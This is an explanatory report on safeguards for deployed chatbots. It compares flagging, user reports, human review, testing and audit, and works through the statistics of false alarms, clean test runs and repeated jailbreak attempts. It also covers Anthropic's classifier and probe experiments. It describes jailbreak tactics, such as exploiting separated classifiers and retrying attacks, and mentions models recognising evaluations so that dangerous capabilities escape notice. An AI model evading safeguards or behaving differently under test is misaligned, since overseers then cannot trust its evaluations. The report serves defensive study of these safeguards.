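# Safeguards for deployed AI systems: flagging, user reporting, human review, testing and external audit compared

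## The safeguards and where each one acts

Companies that run AI systems for the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, rely on a few safeguards, measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system in use. Software automatically marks suspicious content (content flagging). Users and other affected people complain about what the system did (user reports), and trained staff judge the cases that reach them (human review). Testers run fixed sets of checks before release and at each change (regular testing), and search for inputs that make the system fail (adversarial testing, or red teaming). Sometimes a party independent of the company examines the safeguards as a whole against stated criteria (external audit).

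AI companies borrowed most of these safeguards from other fields. Flagging, report buttons, review queues and appeals come from social media moderation. Red teaming and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, come from computer security. External audit follows the model of financial audit, where an independent firm checks a company's accounts against published standards. The fit is imperfect because other people can see and report a social media post, but the only person who sees a chatbot conversation is usually the user.

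### One conversation, step by step

Suppose an adult spends several evenings telling a chatbot about a former manager. The first messages only express anger. On the second evening the user asks about the manager's daily routine, and on the third asks for help planning an attack.

The model's training acts first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for historical or educational purposes. So the model should talk on the first evening and refuse on the third. Refusing on the third is harder, and OpenAI acknowledges that one message can look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something worse. A refusal also only withholds help. The user can rephrase the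 request, perhaps finding a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), and people at the company may never hear of it.

A classifier scores the conversation as it happens. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text, image or conversation is to break a rule. The company chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers some action. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous users but also flags more harmless ones, such as crime novelists. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once, each covering one kind of harm.

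OpenAI lists detection tools besides classifiers, including blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Hash matching detects many child abuse images, and it accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC, the US child-protection clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Hash matching cannot detect the angry user's messages, because they are not copies of known material.

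A high score can trigger some responses without human review. Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model processes along with the user's words, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. It may also temporarily switch on more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that it may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

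A flag can also send the case to a person. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, working in secure systems that limit what they can see about the user. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because automated tools may pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. In this case, the reviewer has to decide from text whether the former manager is a character in a thriller, someone the user is venting about after a bad week, or a target. Anthropic has published less about this stage. It combines automated systems with human review, investigates patterns of violations, and may then act on the account.

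The order of steps can depend on the material. In its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it temporarily removes an image as soon as a classifier marks it as possible child abuse material. A human moderator then decides whether the image is illegal. If it is, the company removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC. Otherwise, staff assess it under OpenAI's ordinary usage policies.

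### What the reviewer can do

The reviewer may dismiss the case. OpenAI and Anthropic also issue warnings, which are less severe than bans and which users can contest, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic warns customers who build their own products on Claude when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds.

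If OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts, and it tries to detect new ones. If the user appeals, OpenAI reviews the decision. At Anthropic, a banned user appeals by logging in to the closed account and filling out a form.

Escalation means passing a case to a more senior reviewer, an outside expert, a family member or the police. OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases, which it investigates for longer under structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It does not require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time, which matters in the example because the user has named a target but no date. If a parent has linked a teenager's account,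 OpenAI may notify the parent of possible acute distress, without giving access to the conversations.

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to the police for the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations were behind the total, or how many arrests or charges there were. Anthropic also refers chats to the police, as *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in connection with an arrest in Florida.

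The threshold for referral is the most disputed part of the procedure, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada intensified the dispute. When a government asks for user data, Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that may bring imminent physical harm or death. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the wider discretion in the company's newer terms because the company itself judges whether it has a "good-faith belief", and categories such as "serious harm" could stretch under a government that criminalises protest. The essay also counts more than twenty legal cases alleging that OpenAI failed to act on users who were moving toward violence or suicide. A company can therefore be criticised for referring too many users or too few, and different people are harmed in each case.

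### The report button

A user report opens a case without a classifier. In ChatGPT, the user taps the thumbs-down icon under a message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to an OpenAI help page. Anyone with a link to a shared conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Anthropic provides a report button on shared chats, a form for outputs that break its policies or local law, and an email address for safety problems. It asks people who email to include enough detail to replicate the problem. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently file unfounded ones, according to its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*.

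User reporting would not help the former manager, because the manager cannot see the conversation and the user does not want to report it. Reports are better suited to other harms, such as a reply that frightened or misled the person who received it, or something a user chose to publish. They can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody has built a classifier to detect.

### Approval, testing and audit

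With human approval, an AI system's action takes effect only once a person consents, whereas human review happens after the event. Approval matters most for agents, which are systems that send messages, spend money or change files on someone's behalf. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set rules for what the agent may do on its own, with a separate check before it acts. Both approval and review are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

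Testing and audit examine the system and the company, and don't act directly on any single user's conversation. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs safety evaluations against its usage policy, including ambiguous cases and long conversations. It also assesses risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checks for bias. Its own models grade many of the safety answers, with human review as a further check. The results can change what the company ships. When tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer suggested it could aid spammers, Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse before launching it.

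A fixed test set finds the failures its designers thought of, and red teams look for others. Anthropic uses internal and external red teams to look for deception, jailbreaks, unexpected capabilities, and misuse such as fraud or incitement to violence. In the example above, a regular test might replay a hundred versions of the three evenings after every update and count the refusals, while a red teamer would try different wordings to get the attack plan.

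Both kinds of testing assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes a test from real deployment, has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release.

An external auditor could check whether the company did what it said, including whether reviewers received their training, whether referrals followed the written criteria, and whether the test results support the public claims. The auditor does not ban users or retrain models, so an audit changes something only if the company, a regulator or a customer acts on the findings.

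| Safeguard | Who acts | When | On what information | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model | During the reply | The conversation | The reply |
| Content flagging | Classifiers and matching tools | During or after the conversation | Inputs, outputs, account activity | Blocks or steers a reply; opens a case |
| User report | A user or affected person | After seeing an output | What that person saw | Opens a case |
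| Human review | Trained staff | After a flag or report | The item, its context, past behaviour | Dismissal, warning, ban, escalation |
| Human approval | The user or an operator | Before an action takes effect | The proposed action | Lets the action proceed or stops it |
| Regular testing | Company testers | Before release and at each change | Answers to a fixed test set | Training, filters, the release decision |
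| Adversarial testing | Red teams, bounty hunters | Before release and during use | Responses to hostile inputs | Training, filters, the release decision |
| External audit | An independent party | At intervals | Records, interviews and tests, as access allows | Findings for others to act on |

Refusal, blocking and approval are forms of prevention, because they can stop a harmful output or action. Flags for review, user reports, tests and audits are forms of detection, and bans, police referrals, retraining and repaired filters are forms of correction. A tool's category can depend on its setting. For example, a classifier is prevention when it blocks a reply but detection when it only alerts a reviewer. Detection doesn't reduce harm until a correction follows, so the number of flags is a poor measure of safety.

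### Measuring whether a safeguard works

Three measures describe how well a safeguard sorts cases. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. The last two are easy to confuse, but when harmful conversations are very rare, a classifier with a tiny false positive rate may still have low precision, with false alarms making up most of its flags.

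A company can estimate precision from its reviewers' verdicts if the reviewers are right. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the harmful conversations that nothing flagged. To find those, someone must read a random sample of private chats, plant test cases, or wait for the harm to be discovered some other way.

Published totals rarely provide any of the three. Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that is not a false positive rate, because most banned users seem not to have appealed and the bans cover people in unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service as well as harmful use. Even a good recall figure would not show whether harm fell, since a banned user can go to another chatbot.

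Companies use several safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth, which OpenAI calls essential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its members typically layer their measures and test them individually and together, because measures that work on their own can fail when combined.

How much the layers add depends on how they connect. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier flagged can remove false alarms, which raises precision, but cannot recover a conversation that the classifier missed. The pair's recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of flagged harmful cases that the reviewer recognises, so it cannot exceed the classifier's own. User reports are valuable because they can bring missed conversations to the reviewer without passing through the classifier. Layers can also fail on the same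 cases. If a classifier comes from the same family of models as the chatbot it monitors, some ways of disguising a harmful request may well work on both.

A mature safeguard here means one with a settled method, known error rates, and independent measurement in real use. A settled method ensures that two companies mean the same thing when they say they have the safeguard. With known error rates, a buyer or regulator can see what it misses. Independent measurement guards against a company grading its own work on its own test cases. The Frontier Model Forum describes protective measures for the most capable models as still "nascent". Anthropic tells users on a help page that its detection models and filters may produce false positives and false negatives, but the page gives no rate for either.

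## What the arithmetic implies for each safeguard

Some limits on these safeguards follow from arithmetic and hold for any product. Inputs below without a cited source are illustrative round numbers. Researchers have measured classifiers' error rates on test sets, but companies rarely publish how common harmful conversations are in real use, and much of the arithmetic depends on that rate.

### Rare harms and false alarms

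Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 95 / 1,095, or about 9%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms.

In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful), then:

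precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

When b is tiny, the false positive rate affects precision much more than recall does. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 49%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then respond to the alarms, but did not test this.

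A detector that is useful in one setting can be nearly useless in another. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a hypothetical defence against impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 8.3% at one in a thousand, and 0.9% at one in ten thousand. Precision measured on a test set can therefore be badly misleading. If half of the conversations in the set were harmful, the chatbot classifier above would have a precision of 99.9%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, and suggests limiting some checks to high-stakes moments, such as a large money transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

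### Checks in series and channels in parallel

Now add a reviewer who reads all 1,095 flagged conversations and confirms 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% | 95% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 76 | about 50 | 60% | 76% |

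Human review raises precision a great deal but lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.76 (0.95 × 0.80), because the reviewer dismisses a fifth of the harmful conversations the classifier flags. Of the 24 harmful conversations that go undetected, the classifier missed 5 and the reviewer dismissed 19. A perfect classifier with the same reviewer would catch only 4 more, while a perfect reviewer with the same classifier would catch 19 more. At five minutes a case, review takes about 91 hours per million conversations.

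*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the same arrangement in HIV testing. Laboratories start with a test that has high recall, so they can save a more expensive test with few false positives for people who were positive on the first.

Every additional check that a case must pass means more cases are missed. If a senior reviewer must also recognise the danger before the company calls the police, and does so 80% of the time, recall falls to 61%.

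The reviewer's 5% error rate is probably the most optimistic assumption. The harmless conversations that reach the reviewer, such as a thriller writer's, have already looked harmful to a classifier and may well look harmful to a person too. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them as harmful, precision is only 28%.

By contrast, channels in parallel raise recall, because a case escapes only if every channel misses it. If two channels have recalls r₁ and r₂ and their misses are independent, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). User reports therefore add more when the classifier is weaker. If users report 20% of harmful conversations, adding their reports to a classifier that catches 50% would raise recall to 60%, but adding them to one that catches 95% would raise it only to 96%.

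False alarms also add up when safeguards run in parallel. Suppose two classifiers each have 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. If a company acts when either one flags a conversation, it catches 96 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 2,000 harmless ones. If it acts only when both do, it catches 64 and wrongly flags about one.

Those figures assume that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. If the second classifier misses 12 of the 20 conversations that the first misses, rather than the 4 that chance would predict, the pair catches 88 of the 100. If it misses all 20, it adds nothing. Shared mistakes also weaken the stricter rule, which flags a conversation only when both classifiers do. If half of the first classifier's 1,000 false alarms also trigger the second, the company still wrongly flags 500 conversations.

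Statisticians handle this with a covariance term. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the combined recall of parallel tests as 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c], where c is the amount by which the rate of shared misses exceeds the rate expected by chance. In the example with 12 shared misses, c is 0.08. Often c is unknown. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers typically don't report dependence between tests and that analysts commonly assume independence because it simplifies the math.

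AI companies have particular reason to worry about c, because the chatbot, the classifier and the model that grades the safety tests may be closely related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. These were mistakes on benchmark questions and code, so the overlap in missed harmful conversations could be larger or smaller. Still, users reporting from their own experience probably share fewer of a classifier's blind spots than a second classifier does.

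### Clean test results

Suppose a company runs n tests and sees no failures. If the system fails at rate p, and each test is an independent random draw from real use, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had seen no complications so far. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would fail about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to ten failures, the company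 would need 3 million clean tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to publicly available safety tests. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. Kaur argues that such tests still have value. If the worrying failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model below 5%. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same standard takes almost 300,000 prompts. Kaur also found that a single observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run of 520 prompts when the failure rate in question is below about 1 in 750. This is a good argument for searching for rare failures directly.

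Real tests are also not independent random draws. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to 34,000 failures in 10 million uses. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide.

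Test results also depend on the mix of prompts. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Some difference is expected because harmful prompts should differ from ordinary ones, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare. Still, finding no failures on one mix of prompts does not limit how high the failure rate could be on another, unless someone can show how the two mixes are related.

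Readers can apply the rule of three only if they know n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding convention does not even show that the testers saw zero failures.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

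Suppose that half of attackers succeed within ten tries, which is roughly the rate Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) gave in *Second Key Update* for inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. If each try independently has the same chance p of succeeding, then (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so 1 − p is about 0.933 and p is about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts therefore fails half the time against someone who tries ten times. If each try were ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker would still have an even chance after about a hundred tries.

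A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* describes an Anthropic evaluation that gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge, and a Google one that allowed between 5 and 30. Under the formula, an attack with a 7% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 30% of the time with five tries and almost 90% of the time with thirty.

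The same prompt can produce different results because language models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples for each configuration it tested. Estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples and settled at a higher level after more. One small model failed about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

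The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. An attacker who learns from each refusal will improve faster than the formula predicts. But some attacks may never work. If half of all attacks succeed at once and the other half never do, the success rate within ten tries is again 50%, and it is still 50% after a hundred, where the formula predicts 99.9%. Testers need to publish success rates for several numbers of tries to distinguish these cases. Kaur makes a related point about red teaming, that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial and so can't use the rule of three with n = 100.

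Flagging can help by limiting the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 6.7%, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability 20%. Let s be the chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned. The attacker either succeeds now or fails, avoids a ban and is back at the start:

s = 0.067 + 0.933 × 0.80 × s

This gives the attacker a chance of success, s, of about 26%, whereas an attacker with unlimited tries would almost certainly succeed. If the attacker can open two more accounts after being banned, the chance rises to 60%, so much of a ban's value depends on detecting replacement accounts.

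### Estimating what every safeguard missed

The first example assumed that there were 100 harmful conversations. A real company could estimate the number from a random sample of unflagged items, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes for social media, but a modest sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three as many as 300 in the full million could still be harmful. With 95 caught, recall could be as low as 24%.

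Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed for counting animals, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose that flagging finds 200 harmful conversations, users report 50, and 10 are on both lists. Flagging found 10 of the 50 reported cases, or 20%. If the reported cases are typical, flagging found 20% of all cases, and the total is 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. The general formula is:

total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

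The two lists together hold 240 different cases, so the estimate implies that 760 more are on neither list. The estimate is also imprecise when the overlap is small. If the overlap had happened to be 6, the estimate would have been 1,667.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the method's conditions: the lists must be independent, staff must match records correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. Every listed case must also be actually harmful, which raw flags and reports don't guarantee.

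User reports break the equal-chance condition most obviously, because someone planning an attack has no reason to report the conversation. Suppose that 150 of the 200 flagged cases involve attack planning. The estimated total for all other cases is then 50 × 50 / 10 = 250. The reports contain no information about how many attack-planning cases went unflagged, so the true total of both kinds could be 400 or 40,000. Drug regulators face a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, and their guidance advises against using them to calculate how often side effects occur, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

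Flags and user reports are also not independent. Classifiers and users may both be more likely to catch a graphic reply, which enlarges the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimate too low. If flagging doubles the odds that a user reports a case, 1,520 cases are missing from both lists, twice the estimate. Blocking makes the estimate too high, because users cannot report a reply they never saw. If flagging halves the odds of a report, only 380 cases are missing from both lists, half the estimate.

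Referrals between the lists also distort the estimate. If staff flagged five of the ten shared cases only because a user report led them to look, those five should not count as flagged, and the estimate becomes 195 × 50 / 5 = 1,950. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed how serious this problem can be, using records of problem drug users in England. Their lists came from treatment services, arrests and probation, and officials routinely refer people from one to another. The lists held 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

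The method can still work when researchers understand how the lists depend on each other. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, simulated disease surveillance with referrals and unequal chances of detection. Every estimator was biased in at least one scenario, but methods that allowed for earlier detections came within 20–30% of the true total in the most complex one.

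In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents by replaying recorded sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. When two logs lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was typically off by about 50 actions, but the interval was typically less than 4 actions wide, so the interval's width did not reveal the error. When Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end and used a different estimator, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults.

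A chatbot company could get a more independent second list by having reviewers read randomly chosen conversations without seeing the flags. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, reviewers would have to read 50,000 to find 50. At five minutes each, that would take more than 4,000 hours.

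## Experiments on automated content flagging

Researchers measure classifiers' error rates by testing them on labelled text, paying people to attack them, or running them on live traffic without acting on their flags. These methods test different things, so a classifier that does well on one may do badly on another.

### How a flagging system is built

A flagging system starts with written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic call their rules a constitution, which lists both permitted and restricted content. Their chemical weapons example permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. They found the permitted list essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

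A language model then writes training examples based on the rules. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training, which would write both harmful and harmless answers. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks and mixed in harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real harmful conversations.

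Their system had two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the reply as the chatbot produced it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Training minimised this quantity:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all positions of (cross-entropy between the full reply's label and the estimate at that position)

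Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The next-token loss, included with weight λ, measures how badly the classifier predicts text and helps stop the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly. In use, one high score is enough to stop a reply, so only the highest score so far matters. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the training from the score at each position to the running maximum.

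The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Checking everything with a large classifier is expensive. A monitor as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of running the chatbot, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Companies therefore often use a cascade, in which a cheap check passes doubtful cases to a costlier one. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that choose what an internal model, Safety Reasoner, will assess. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have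 to wait for it. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check, since each one only triggers a second check.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The cheapest first check uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

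p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

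Researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes, though simple to compute, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. They wanted more tests against attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues improved their probe by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not cause a whole reply to be flagged. They also gave the most weight to positions where the probe's harm score was highest, because training would otherwise have penalised the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless.

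OpenAI also uses probes. *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, a study listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases*, covers monitors that the company deploys to help detect and interrupt rule-breaking in real time. Probes are also the first layer of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal use of its models, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

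One drawback of probes is that each is developed for a particular version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test probes on that version, while companies often compress or fine-tune the model later. A company that updates its chatbot may therefore need to retest the probe and perhaps retrain it.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

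Sharma and colleagues ran two main experiments on two different sets of classifiers. In the first, they invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000.

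A language model graded the answers against key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail, although nine answered more than six at that standard. At full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

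One report at first appeared to answer everything. The researchers found that the classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the safeguard failed because an engineering error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers had deliberately favoured robustness over usefulness.

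They also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different protections in place:

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Still, the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than safety training did.

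For the second experiment, the researchers built classifiers from a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Automatically generated attacks that used methods absent from the training data succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. With the classifiers, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations. The rise was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the chatbot took 23.7% more compute.

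Safety training alone let through 14% of attacks in one test and 86% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks used, since the researchers had removed any automated attack that failed even against an unguarded model. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacks.

People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the usable version, which had the low refusal rate, underwent only automated tests.

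### The successor in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between two classifiers, because the one that read the reply did not see the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. This used 50% more compute, so they then built a cascade and later put a probe at the front of it.

The researchers tested each design by paying people to try to make it answer eight questions about weapons. They classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

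| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Added compute, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on this system, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions at half detail. The researchers also ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which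 records what a system would have done without acting on it.

The evidence is strong for lower cost but weaker for greater robustness, because the vulnerability counts are small. At the older system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 on average. If queries were independent, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and questions also changed between some tests.

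Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of that drop did not come from the new design. The older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison.

Combining the probe with a classifier seems to help because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Using a different kind of classifier therefore appears to have reduced the shared-miss term c from the arithmetic of parallel checks. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but they found that equal weights were close to the best.

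Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Public attack competitions also test safeguards against more varied attackers.

A successful jailbreak may still produce poor answers. Two attacks of the kind that worked on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that lower the model's performance less.

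Both papers count universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who can retry a failed step, or find the missing information in a library, would do much better. Counting universal jailbreaks is also less suitable for harms that take only one answer.

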